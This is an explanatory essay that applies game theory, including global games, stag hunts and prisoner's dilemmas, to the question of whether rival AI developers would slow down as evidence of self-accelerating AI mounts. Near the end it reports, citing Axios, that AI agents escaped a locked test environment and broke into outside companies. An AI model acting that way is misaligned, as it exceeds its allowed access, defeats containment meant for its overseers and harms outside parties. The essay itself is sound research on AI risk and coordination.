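# When would AI developers slow down? Global-games models of coordination on private evidence of self-accelerating AI

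## What is the question, and what is a global game?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system designs a better AI system, which then designs a better one still. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when I. J. Good wrote of an "intelligence explosion", and it stayed speculative for decades. By 2026, AI was speeding up part of the work of building new AI, and some leaders of the top AI companies were saying publicly that they would prefer everyone to go slower. Each company must therefore choose whether to hold back frontier development (slow) or continue at full speed (proceed). It sees signs, many of them internal, of how strongly AI is accelerating AI research, and it may read them as evidence of danger, but it does not see what its rivals see. If it slows and they do not, it loses ground and the danger remains.

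Global games are a branch of game theory that deals, roughly, with decisions in which the players would benefit from acting together and each has a private, slightly inaccurate estimate of how large that benefit is.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with two chief executives describing the predicament at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed: "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world." But he added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement" under which both sides slow down.

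### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

In economics, a game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A player's best response is the action that gives them the highest payoff given what the others do. An action is dominant if it is the best response whatever the others do. A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a combination of actions in which everyone is playing a best response, so nobody gains by switching alone. This makes an equilibrium stable, but not necessarily good.

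The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of a stable, bad outcome. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher developed it at the research organisation RAND in 1950, and Albert Tucker later named it (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*). The police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if they both stayed silent than if they both betrayed.

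The press has described the AI companies' choice in these terms, for instance in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Whether the description is right depends on the payoffs, and Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, works out how. His two players each decide whether to set off recursive self-improvement, which amounts to choosing between proceeding and slowing. He sets the benefit of proceeding to 1 and writes r for the danger, meaning the expected harm that each player suffers when one of them proceeds. If both slow, both get 0. Then he looks at two extreme assumptions about what happens when both proceed. On one, the harms add up, so that each player suffers 2r. On the other, a second process adds nothing to the danger of the first, because such processes either always end in catastrophe or never do. The payoffs to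 one developer, for a value of r that Conitzer uses in each case, are these:

| Own choice | Rival's choice | Harms add up, r = 0.75 | Harms do not add up, r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Slows | 0 | 0 |
| Proceed | Slows | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| Slow | Proceeds | −0.75 | −1.5 |
| Proceed | Proceeds | −0.5 | −0.5 |

When harms add up and r = 0.75, proceeding is better than slowing by 0.25 whatever the rival does. Both developers therefore proceed and get −0.5 each, though they would have got 0 each if both had slowed. This is a prisoner's dilemma, but it arises only for a fairly narrow range of danger, when r is between 0.5 and 1. A developer that proceeds gains 1 and adds r to its own harm, whatever the rival does, so proceeding is dominant when r is below 1 and slowing is dominant when r is above 1. When r is below 0.5, both developers proceed and are better off than if both had slowed.

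The last column is a different game. If the rival slows, slowing is now the best response (0 against −0.5). If the rival proceeds, proceeding is the best response (−0.5 against −1.5), because the danger is there anyway and the developer may as well have the benefit. Neither action is dominant. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after the story of two hunters who can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. It is a kind of coordination game: each player wants to match the other, and so there are two equilibria, one in which both slow and one in which both proceed. (There is also an equilibrium in which the players randomise.)

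Conitzer offers a better story for the AI case. Two neighbours share a house that may be extremely flammable. If it is, one tenant's candles will burn down the whole house. A tenant living there alone would never light a candle, but a tenant whose neighbour is already lighting them gains no safety by refraining. Both lighting candles is therefore an equilibrium, though a crazy one. Conitzer's best guess is that the neighbours would end up there out of habit, because they got used to lighting candles when the candles were small, and each still expects the other to carry on now that the candles are large.

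Abraham and colleagues find a similar divide in a model of two countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can substitute for people at most or all economically and militarily relevant tasks). Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of building it first, but any acceleration lowers both countries' payoffs by c. Suppose accelerating alone raises that chance from 50 to 70 percent, and coming first is worth 10 more than coming second. The gain is then 0.2 × 10 = 2. If c is below 2, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is above 2, it is a coordination game, in which mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable. The coordination game arises partly because Abraham and colleagues assume that c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, which is Conitzer's second extreme. Conitzer thinks the right model probably lies somewhere between his two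 extremes.

The Davos remarks sound like a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player who knew that every rival would pause would still do better by carrying on, but Hassabis and Amodei both said that they would rather pause. Fudenberg and Koh read the remarks this way in *Racing to Ruin*, where the obstacle in their model is "coordination, not competition" when risk is high enough. The remarks are limited evidence, because Hassabis was asked whether he would advocate a pause, not whether his company would carry one out, and an executive gives up nothing by telling an audience that he would prefer a safer world. If the remarks are sincere, though, the question is which of two equilibria the companies end up in, and the payoffs alone do not settle that.

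### What private evidence changes

Both columns of the table assume that the two developers know r, and know that they both know it. Neither assumption holds. Outsiders can learn only a little about self-acceleration directly. Conitzer tried the simplest test he could think of: as an ordinary user, he asked an AI system to train a new language model from scratch. It did so from a single prompt. The resulting model was poor, which he attributes largely to scale. He adds that more capable systems inside the companies are surely doing such work with fewer restrictions and far more resources. The developers therefore hold much of the best evidence, and each has its own.

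Game theorists call evidence that only one player holds a private signal, and usually write it as the truth plus an error. A small error leaves each player's own information nearly as good, but it destroys common knowledge, which requires that everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Suppose that each developer's reading of the danger can be off by up to 0.5 in either direction, and that one developer reads 3. It knows that the true danger is at least 2.5 and that its rival might be reading as little as 2. A rival reading 2 would have to allow that the danger is 1.5 and that the first developer is reading 1. A developer reading 1 could not rule out a danger of 0.5, at which anyone with Conitzer's payoffs would proceed. Both developers may be sure that the danger is serious, and each may even be sure that the other is sure, but this chain ends after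 a few steps.

Common knowledge allows two equilibria to exist. If everybody knows the danger exactly, and knows that everybody knows it, then "we all slow" and "we all proceed" can each hold simply because everybody expects it. Without common knowledge, a developer has to work out what a rival with a somewhat different reading of the danger would do, and what that rival would expect in turn.

Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme turned this reasoning into a theory in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993), which defines a global game as one in which chance draws the payoffs from a known class of games and each player observes the draw with some noise. They showed that in games with two players and two actions, as the noise shrinks towards zero, this reasoning leaves the players only the risk-dominant equilibrium, a concept they took from John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. In a symmetric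 game of this kind, the risk-dominant action is the one a player would choose if the other player seemed equally likely to take either action.

The risk-dominant action is not always the one that is best for both developers. In the last column of the table, a developer that thinks its rival is equally likely to slow or proceed expects (0 − 1.5)/2 = −0.75 from slowing and −0.5 from proceeding. Proceeding is therefore risk-dominant, although both would be better off if both slowed. If the danger rises from 1.5 to 3, slowing becomes risk-dominant, with an expected payoff of −1.5 against −2 for proceeding.

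Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin extended the idea from two players to many and applied it to currency crises. Their 1998 paper, "Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks", concerns traders who must decide whether to bet against a currency whose exchange rate a government is defending. An attack is profitable if enough traders join it. With complete information, a moderately weak currency can survive or collapse depending only on what the traders expect of one another. Morris and Shin let each trader see the state of the economy with a little noise, which leaves a single equilibrium in which the currency falls if the economy is weaker than a certain level and holds if it is stronger. Economists can then study how a policy moves that threshold, whereas it is hard to study a policy's effects with a model in which either outcome can happen for no reason. Ady Pauzner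 and co-authors later extended the uniqueness result to any number of players and actions, provided that each player's incentive to take a higher action rises when others do so. They also found that which outcome survives may depend on fine details of the noise.

Suppose that, whatever its rival did, an AI developer would not slow at some low level of danger and would slow at some high level. Suppose also that one developer's slowing makes slowing more attractive to the other, and that each has a private and fairly accurate reading of the danger. The central claim would then be that there is one cut-off, and a developer slows if its reading is above it and proceeds if its reading is below. This cut-off can be well above the point at which all of them would gain by slowing together. In the range between the two, they proceed even though each has good evidence that they should all slow.

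The standard global game treats disagreement about danger as noise in the players' private evidence, so two players who saw the same evidence would draw the same conclusion. But some disagreement has other sources. In October 2026, at an event run by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement. The suggestions ranged from fixing cyber vulnerabilities to ensuring that the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. He attributes this range to the participants having different scenarios in mind, rather than having seen different facts. Abraham and colleagues rightly list differing perceptions and private information as separate complications, and a global game deals only with private information.

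### What the literature holds

A search of the web and recent preprints found no published global game in which AI developers decide whether to slow down. The search did not specifically cover online forums or SSRN and NBER, the two large collections of economics working papers, so one may exist. Abraham and colleagues assume complete information and leave incomplete information to future work. Conitzer's model has no private signals. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), in which racing and pacing can both be equilibria, surveys earlier models of AI races and names no global game among them. The closest model in that survey, by Emery-Xu and colleagues, has incomplete information about rivals' capabilities.

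Most related work models races in which all competitors share a risk of disaster. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026), each lab gains by arriving earlier and bears only part of the hazard that its speed adds. In an illustrative calibration, three racing labs get through the takeoff, the period of very rapid AI progress, in 18 months, while a common rule would stretch it to 69 months. One lab's restraint does not slow the race, since each lab still gains as much from speeding up. If real incentives work this way, a global game is the wrong tool, because one developer's slowing gives the others no added reason to slow.

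*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) questions whether evidence of danger would slow a race. In its model, a limited disaster raises the players' estimate of the danger but changes their behavior little, because the winner still takes nearly everything and the pressure to move first remains. The disaster can even speed up the race. This conclusion depends heavily on the winner-takes-all prize, but it illustrates how a developer can come to believe the danger is greater without becoming more willing to slow down.

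Two papers come close to the missing model, so it may exist even though the search did not find it. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* has two competing labs, each with a private early-warning system, that decide whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show each other their evidence. The labs set their risk thresholds too high to act on because they fear losing their place in the race, and a lab can undermine trust in shared evidence by disclosing selectively to make a warning look more severe. Private evidence and thresholds are features of a global game, although the abstract does not use the term. *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information* (2026) contains a game with the right form, in which two players continue or withdraw depending on whether a private signal clears a threshold. It concludes that less transparency can make survival possible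 when failure is irreversible.

The running example in the following sections is new, but it is built from published parts. The payoffs start from Conitzer's. If both developers proceed, the second adds a quarter as much danger as the first, which puts the example between his two extremes. The second must add some danger because the argument for a single cut-off requires a level of danger at which slowing is worthwhile even if the rival proceeds. If the second adds nothing, no such level exists. A developer that proceeds while its rival slows gains an extra 0.5, and one that slows while its rival proceeds loses 1, loosely following the first-mover advantage in Abraham and colleagues. The private signals come from Carlsson and van Damme. All the numbers are illustrative and not based on measurements of any real company.

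## Does one developer's slowdown make others more willing to slow?

An action is a strategic complement if it becomes more attractive to each player when others take it, and a strategic substitute if it becomes less attractive. The argument for a single cut-off works only if slowing is a complement, meaning that a developer becomes more willing to slow as it grows more confident that its rival will. Commentators on AI races disagree about whether this is true. Some think proceeding is better whatever the rival does. Others think a rival's restraint removes the main reason to proceed, and still others see it as a chance to pull ahead.

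### The payoffs of the running example

Conitzer heard people at the FAR.AI event describe the decision to start recursive self-improvement as a prisoner's dilemma, while others, including the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, said this was inaccurate. In Conitzer's own game, either side can be right, depending on the danger r and whether harms add up.

The running example covers both cases and the ground between them. It keeps Conitzer's benefit of 1 and danger of r and adds three quantities. The added-risk share k is the danger that a second developer adds, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (as much as the first). The lead gain g is the extra benefit of proceeding while the rival slows. The lone-slowdown loss L is the ground that a developer loses by slowing while the rival proceeds. One developer's payoffs are then:

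| Own choice | Rival slows | Rival proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0 | −r − L |
| Proceed | 1 + g − r | 1 − (1 + k)r |

Subtracting the bottom row from the top row gives the gain from slowing. If the rival slows, the gain is r − 1 − g, because the developer avoids the whole danger r but gives up the benefit of 1 and the lead g. If the rival proceeds, the gain is kr − 1 − L. The danger r is there anyway, so the developer avoids only the kr it would have added, and it gives up the benefit and takes the loss L from falling behind.

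The rival's restraint therefore changes the gain from slowing by r(1 − k) + L − g. The two developers' slowdowns are complements when this change is positive and substitutes when it is negative. The term r(1 − k) is the harm that a developer can prevent only if its rival also holds back. For the same reason, the tenant in Conitzer's example of a flammable house might light candles once the neighbour has lit some.

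Both of Conitzer's versions set g and L to 0. When harms add up fully, k is 1 and the expression is 0, so a developer has no reason to care what its rival does. Gan's racing labs are in much the same position. When harms do not add up at all, k is 0 and the expression equals r, so the rival's choice matters more as the danger grows.

With k = 0.25, g = 0.5 and L = 1, the expression becomes 0.75r + 0.5, which is positive at every level of danger. Slowing is thus always a complement in the running example, but the kind of game still changes as r rises:

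| Payoff to one developer | r = 1 | r = 3 | r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Proceed alone | 0.5 | −1.5 | −8.5 |
| Slow alone | −2 | −4 | −11 |
| Both proceed | −0.25 | −2.75 | −11.5 |
| Gain from slowing if the rival slows | −0.5 | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| Gain from slowing if the rival proceeds | −1.75 | −1.25 | 0.5 |

At r = 1 the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival slows, a developer's loss from slowing falls from 1.75 to 0.5. Slowing is therefore a strategic complement even here, but both developers proceed because slowing still leaves each worse off. At r = 3 they are in a stag hunt, since each does best to match the other. At r = 10 each would slow whatever the other did. The game is a prisoner's dilemma for dangers between 0.8 and 1.5 and a stag hunt for dangers between 1.5 and 8.

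Someone who calls the race a prisoner's dilemma can therefore accept that one developer's slowdown makes others more willing to slow. They claim only that the effect is too weak to make slowing the better choice.

### Would a developer carry on if everyone else stopped?

In July 2026 Axios called the labs' position "the classic prisoner's dilemma", because everyone may be safer slowing together but any lab or country that slows alone risks defeat. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had also acknowledged, in a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", that no single lab could slow down under "intense competitive pressure". Axios and the signatories are describing a large L, but a stag hunt can have a large L too. The two games differ in how a developer would respond if everyone else stopped, which depends only on whether r exceeds 1 + g, not on L.

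The same article's financial evidence better supports the prisoner's dilemma. Axios reports that roughly 40 percent of the stock market is now tied to AI. Stakes like these raise the benefit of proceeding, which lowers r, because r is the harm measured in units of that benefit.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the pro-racing view as a payoff matrix in which racing is dominant for both sides, and then rejects it. One of its objections is that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. This means that the choices are complements, which can be true even in a prisoner's dilemma, as the r = 1 column shows. The objection is therefore not enough without the paper's other arguments, that racing has serious downsides and that its advocates may overrate the upside. If those arguments are right, r is higher or g is lower, which could turn the dilemma into a different game.

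The most thorough case against a pause is an online essay, *Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, which argues that no rational, self-preserving actor can choose to pause, however dangerous it thinks superintelligence might be. The essay begins with the folk theorem, a game theory result that players can sustain cooperation in a repeated game if they care enough about future rounds. But in the essay's view, whoever built superintelligence first might gain a lead nobody could ever close, leaving no future rounds in which to punish a cheat. The essay adds that nobody could verify compliance, because work towards superintelligence can look like ordinary development or safety research until it succeeds.

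The folk theorem matters only if the game is a prisoner's dilemma, where players need the threat of later punishment because each would otherwise gain by cheating today. At r = 3 in the running example, a developer that expects its rival to slow does better by slowing, even if they play only once. Verification still matters, because a developer in a stag hunt slows only if it expects its rival to slow, and it has little basis for that expectation if it cannot inspect the rival's work.

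The essay's last step uses minimax regret, a rule for choosing without reliable probabilities. The chooser works out the most it could lose by taking each action instead of the best alternative, then picks the action for which this maximum loss is smallest. A country that pauses might lose the future to a rival that cheated, while a country that cheats risks only sanctions or a military strike, so the essay concludes that a country should cheat. But these losses leave out the danger itself. Suppose the developers in the running example know only that the danger, r, is between 0 and 4. The worst regret from slowing is 2, if there was no danger and the rival proceeded. The worst regret from proceeding is 2.5, if the danger was 4 and the rival slowed, so under the same rule the developers should slow.

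A reader of the essay similarly objected that a defector may lose everything to the AI it builds, and then has no temptation to cheat. The writer conceded that the prize might then be a lottery rather than a clear reward, but answered that a pause would still attract the most reckless defectors and that nobody could agree on whether it was working. The same reader argued that a joint pause gives people time to learn how to build such systems safely. The running example leaves out this benefit because it sets the payoff from slowing together at 0. If joint slowing were worth something in itself, the gain from slowing would be larger when the rival slows and unchanged when the rival does not, which would make slowing more strongly a complement.

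### The argument for a stag hunt

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, another online essay, starts from the probability q that whoever wins the race loses control of its AI. Winning with a controllable AI has a payoff of W, losing to one has a payoff of −W, and a loss of control has a payoff of −D for everybody. If neither developer builds, both payoffs are 0. If both build, each is equally likely to win.

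A side that builds alone expects (1 − q)W − qD. This is better than the 0 from joint restraint only if q is below W/(W + D), which is 10 percent if losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good. The game is a prisoner's dilemma below that threshold and a stag hunt above it. If the rival builds, building is better than abstaining by (1 − q)W, so mutual building is an equilibrium in both games unless catastrophe is certain.

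In this model, a rival's restraint raises a developer's gain from restraint by qD, so their restraint decisions are complements whenever there is any danger. The essay assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe, so a second builder adds no risk, which corresponds to k = 0. According to the essay's reply to a comment on this assumption, restraint would be the only equilibrium at high enough risk if a loser's AI could also cause a catastrophe. In the running example, restraint is likewise the only equilibrium above r = 8.

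The crossover does not depend on how bad it is to lose the race. The essay uses this fact against the commentator Hunter Ash, who argued that no agreement could hold unless the probability of doom was "well north of 50%", because a side that abstained could not retaliate once its rival had a working superintelligence. His worry, like those Axios reports, is a reason to fear being the only one to stop. The essay's formula gives a threshold of 50 percent only if winning is as good as losing control is bad.

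That ratio is the weak point of the stag-hunt reading. The essay notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have put the probability of doom at 10 percent or more, which at a ratio of nine to one would place them at the crossover or past it. But the ratio is a guess about how they value the outcomes, since there is no public measurement of W for any of the people concerned. One reader pointed out that building superintelligence quickly could determine whether an individual decision-maker dies of old age or lives more or less forever. Someone who believed this might value winning so much more highly that, at a 10 percent probability of doom, they would still be in a prisoner's dilemma.

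### Free-riding on a rival's restraint

A rival's slowing could also make a developer less willing to slow, because it makes the world safer and leaves the lead open. Slowing is then a substitute, which requires g to exceed r(1 − k) + L. For example, with r = 1, k = 0.25, L = 0.5 and a lead gain of g = 2, slowing leaves a developer worse off by 1.25 if its rival proceeds and by 2 if its rival slows. The developer proceeds either way, so this is still a prisoner's dilemma.

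Free-riding changes what developers do only if each prefers to slow when the other proceeds and to proceed when the other slows. Game theorists call this game chicken, after two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. It arises when r is between (1 + L)/k and 1 + g. If harms add up fully, L = 0.5 and g = 1.5, that range is 1.5 to 2.5. At r = 2, a developer gains 0.5 by slowing if its rival proceeds but loses 0.5 by slowing if its rival also slows. In the stable outcomes, one developer slows and the other takes the lead.

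If the second developer adds only a quarter as much danger as the first, the conditions for a game of chicken are much harder to meet. With L still at 0.5, the lead gain would have to exceed 5, or five times the ordinary benefit of proceeding. A developer has little reason to slow down while the other proceeds if its own restraint hardly reduces the danger.

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* describes a milder kind of free-riding. Two firms choose their speed from moment to moment while safety research advances at its own steady rate, and disaster becomes possible when the more capable firm gets ahead of safety. In the cooperative equilibrium, the leader may hold back, but the follower races at full speed until it catches up. After that, both move at the pace of safety research. The follower takes advantage of the leader's restraint, but the restraint can still be worthwhile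 because it leads to both firms keeping that pace.

Pacing stops being worthwhile for the leader if the follower will never slow. In one worked example, the leader can race at once or pace until its rival draws level and then race. If the rival always races, racing at once is worth 0.3448 per unit of the leader's initial profit, about 1.5 percent more than the 0.3396 from pacing first. At the same level of risk in this example, joint pacing is also an equilibrium, and both firms would prefer it. The follower's free-riding therefore does not prevent a coordination game here. Whether it makes sense for the leader to give up its lead for a while depends on what it expects to happen once the firms are tied.

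### When developers choose a speed

Conitzer calls the choice between pressing a button and leaving it alone a convenient abstraction, but adds that people could make it real by agreeing on a clear red line. In practice, developers choose how fast to go and how many precautions to take. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models this by letting each player decide how tightly to restrict its own technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger in the contest for a prize, but past some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everyone. The probability of this depends only on the least careful player.

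A player that is more careful than its most reckless rival gains no safety from the extra care, so it loosens its restrictions. All players therefore choose the same level of restriction in every equilibrium where nobody randomises. Complete recklessness by all players is always an equilibrium. More careful equilibria can also exist, but only if the player that values the prize most would not gain by loosening its restrictions further.

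How much care players can take in equilibrium depends on how decisive a technical advantage is. Suppose two players would each gain a tenth as much from winning the prize as they would lose in a catastrophe, and each player's chance of winning is proportional to its strength. Polborn's formula implies that a level of care can be an equilibrium only if loosening it by 1 percent would lower the chance of survival by at least 0.024 percent. If advantages are ten times as decisive, this threshold rises to 0.24 percent. When the strongest player is nearly sure to win, the only equilibrium is complete recklessness, even if everyone values the prize far less than they fear the catastrophe.

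*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, while safety lowers the risk of doom but delays arrival. According to an account of the paper by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three work, a firm that credibly commits to moving more cautiously should lead its competitors to slow down as well (speeds are complements), and this can leave all of them better off.

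A contest simpler than theirs shows how this can happen. Suppose that a firm with speed s faces a rival with speed t and arrives first with probability s/(s + t). Extra speed raises that probability at the rate t/(s + t)². It also takes resources away from safety, but the firm's own lack of safety does harm only if it arrives first. Dividing the rate by the probability of arriving first gives t/[s(s + t)], a rough measure of the benefit of extra speed relative to the expected harm. For a firm with speed 1, this ratio falls from 0.75 to 0.5 when its rival slows from speed 3 to speed 1. A slower rival also has more resources left for safety, so losing to it is less alarming.

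Complementary speeds do not by themselves produce a stag hunt. If each firm responds to a rival's slowdown by slowing half as much, there is only one pair of speeds at which neither wants to change. A firm that commits to going slower gets its rival to slow somewhat too, but if the commitment is lifted, both gradually return to their original speeds. In a stag hunt, joint slowing would last without the commitment.

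Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value; below it, their expected payoff from achieving AGI is positive. In the UChicago Harris account, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect firms whether or not they took part: "So, they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." The running example has the same feature at r = 3, where proceeding against a rival that proceeds yields −2.75 and slowing yields −4. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a shared catastrophe likewise drops out of the comparison. But it drops out only if somebody else would cause it anyway, so these results give a firm no reason to race when its rivals have stopped.

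More resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner, but they have opposite effects on the risk of doom above and below the critical size. UChicago Harris reports that in a market with fewer players, extra resources may improve safety, because firms can then work on it alongside new capabilities. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms makes the race more dangerous. In Polborn's earlier model, by contrast, two competitors were the most reckless, because in a larger field a small loosening of restrictions is less likely to change who wins. The two models nevertheless give the same result about the shared catastrophe.

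### Which facts decide between the readings

Whether dangers add up depends on the danger. According to Axios, OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and broken into at least two outside companies. Two developers running such agents would presumably cause about twice as many break-ins as one, so k for this kind of harm is close to 1. Takeover by a self-improving AI may be closer to Conitzer's other extreme, with k near 0, if developers use such similar methods that they would all succeed or all fail. The case for treating slowing as a complement is therefore strongest for the disasters that people at events like FAR.AI's worry about most, and weaker for accidents that each company causes separately.

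For accidents with k close to 1, whether one developer's slowdown makes others more willing to slow depends on the balance between g and L. If customers simply move from the slower company to the faster one, the faster company gains what the slower one loses, so g equals L and slowing is a complement for any k below 1. If being alone at the frontier opened new markets while the slower company kept its existing customers, g could exceed L, and free-riding would be a real concern. If the slower company also lost researchers and investors who did not all go to its rival, L could exceed g. The models discussed here don't include estimates of either quantity from company data.

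A more decisive race raises both g and L. This does not by itself turn complements into substitutes, but it does widen the range of r over which developers face a prisoner's dilemma. If g and L both rise by 1 in the running example, the dilemma lasts until r = 2.5 instead of 1.5, and developers slow regardless of each other only above r = 12 instead of 8. Polborn's decisive advantages therefore do harm by making developers willing to take a greater risk for the lead.

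The dispute over the prisoner's dilemma is then mostly about whether r exceeds 1 + g, and the answer can differ within a single company. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster costs a firm only its future profits, and remark that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also counted others' losses. Suppose proceeding is worth $100 billion to a company but carries a 10 percent chance of a disaster that would destroy $1 trillion of its value. The expected harm is $100 billion, so r is 1 and the company is in a prisoner's dilemma. A chief executive who also counts harm to the public, and so puts the loss at $3 trillion, has an r of 3 and is in a stag hunt. On the same evidence, that executive could sincerely prefer to stop if everyone else did, while the company's shareholders would do better if it carried on.

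## How dangerous must things look before slowing is rational?

A developer with no rival would get 1 − r from proceeding and 0 from slowing, so it would slow once r passed 1. In the running example, a developer with a rival proceeds when r is below 1.5 and slows when r is above 8, whatever the rival does. Game theorists call these two ranges dominance regions. The coordination band lies between them, and inside it there are two equilibria, one where both developers slow and one where both proceed.

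Across a wide band of risk, a company's right choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. In the earlier example, proceeding is worth $100 billion to the company and a disaster would destroy $1 trillion, so every 10 percentage points of risk add 1 to r. Without a rival, the company would stop at a 10 percent chance of disaster. With one, it would proceed whatever the rival does only if the chance is below 15 percent, and it would stop whatever the rival does only once the chance reaches 80 percent.

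### How sure of its rival must a developer be?

Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, describe a bet that pays $10,000 if another person accepts a similar bet and costs $90,000 if that person declines. If both accept, both gain, and neither has a reason to back out. Van Damme and Carlsson still believe many people would hesitate, even if the two could talk beforehand. Accepting makes sense only for someone at least 90 percent sure that the other person will accept.

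Slowing inside the coordination band is a bet of the same kind. If the rival also slows, a developer is better off by r − 1.5 than if it had proceeded. If the rival proceeds, the developer is worse off by 2 − 0.25r. To justify slowing, its confidence that the rival will slow must be at least the possible loss divided by the sum of the possible loss and gain, or (1 + L − kr)/[(1 − k)r + L − g].

| Danger r | Gain from slowing if the rival slows | Loss from slowing alone | Confidence needed |
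|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 1.625 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 75% |
| 2.8 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 50% |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1 | 29% |
| 6 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 10% |
| 8 | 6.5 | 0 | 0% |

These figures, like the others below for the running example, are arithmetic on invented payoffs, not findings from a published model of AI developers.

The loss from slowing alone falls only from 1.5 at r = 2 to 1 at r = 4, because one developer's restraint does little to reduce the danger while the other carries on. The gain from slowing together grows four times as fast as that loss shrinks. A developer facing greater danger therefore needs less confidence that its rival will slow too, mainly because it gains more if the rival does.

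### Eliminating strategies from both ends

The table does not show how confident a developer should be. In a global game, we can find this by working out what the rival would do at every possible reading of the danger, starting with the readings where the rival's choice is obvious.

Suppose that both developers know the payoffs but not r. Before seeing any evidence, they consider every level of danger equally likely across a range that extends from below 1.5 to above 8. Each then gets a reading equal to r plus an independent error drawn uniformly from −0.1 to 0.1. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that each developer treats its own reading as the danger it faces. Morris and Shin (2000) use the same shortcut for the simplest proof in *Global Games*, then show that dropping it makes no difference in the limit as the noise vanishes. Here, dropping it would change the final answer from 2.80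 to 2.78.

A developer with a reading below 1.5 proceeds, and its rival can work that out. If a developer reads 1.6, its rival's reading could be anything from 1.4 to 1.8, with a 12.5 percent chance of being below 1.5, where the rival is sure to proceed. The developer can therefore be at most 87.5 percent confident that the rival will slow. It would need to be 94 percent confident to slow at that reading, so it proceeds.

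The same reasoning rules out slowing at every reading up to about 1.62. Once each developer knows that the other proceeds below 1.62, it can repeat the argument from there. The second round rules out slowing at readings up to about 1.72, and the third at readings up to about 1.81.

A matching argument starts at the highest readings and works down. A developer that reads 7.9 sees a 12.5 percent chance that its rival's reading is above 8, where the rival is sure to slow. The developer needs to be only 0.4 percent confident that the rival will slow, so it slows too. The first round of this argument rules out proceeding at readings above about 7.82, and the second rules it out above about 7.66.

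The steps get shorter as the two ends approach each other. Suppose a developer's reading is at the upper edge of the range where the rounds from below have ruled out slowing. Its rival is as likely to have a lower reading as a higher one, and proceeds if its reading is lower. The chance that the rival slows is therefore at most 50 percent, and below 2.8 the developer needs more than that to slow. At the lower edge of the range where the rounds from above have ruled out proceeding, the chance that the rival slows is at least 50 percent, which is enough at any reading above 2.8. The two sets of rounds therefore meet at 2.8 and leave only one strategy, called a threshold strategy, in which a developer slows if its reading is above 2.8 and proceeds if it is below.

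At the cut-off, the gain from slowing with the rival equals the loss from slowing alone, so r − 1 − g = 1 + L − kr. Solving for r gives

r* = (2 + g + L)/(1 + k) = 3.5/1.25 = 2.8.

The company with $1 trillion to lose would therefore continue until it estimated the chance of disaster from one developer's work at 28 percent, nearly three times the level at which it would stop without a rival.

The odds are even because a developer can't tell from its own reading whether its error is larger than its rival's. A developer that reads 2.8 knows only that its reading may be too high or too low. This is true whether errors run to 0.1 or to a millionth, and van Damme and Carlsson find it remarkable that their result doesn't depend on the scale of the errors. The starting belief doesn't have to be flat either, if the noise is small enough. Morris and Shin show that when private readings are very accurate,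 the shape of the players' earlier beliefs hardly affects what they expect of each other.

A developer that reads 2.5 therefore proceeds, although it knows that the danger is at least 2.4, that its rival must know the danger is above 1.5, and that both would do better if both slowed. Van Damme and Carlsson say the dominance regions have a "remote influence" on what happens far from them.

It is fair to doubt that any company reasons through dozens of such rounds. Van Damme and Carlsson concede that their proof requires much more rationality than Rousseau credited to the hunters in his original stag hunt, who did not think even as far ahead as the next day. But developers can reach the same answer without the rounds by using a three-step recipe from Morris and Shin. With two developers, each estimates the danger from its own evidence, supposes that its rival is equally likely to slow or proceed,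 and chooses the action with the higher expected payoff. At a reading of 2.5, the expected payoff is −1.75 from slowing and −1.56 from proceeding, so the developer proceeds, as it does under the round-by-round reasoning.

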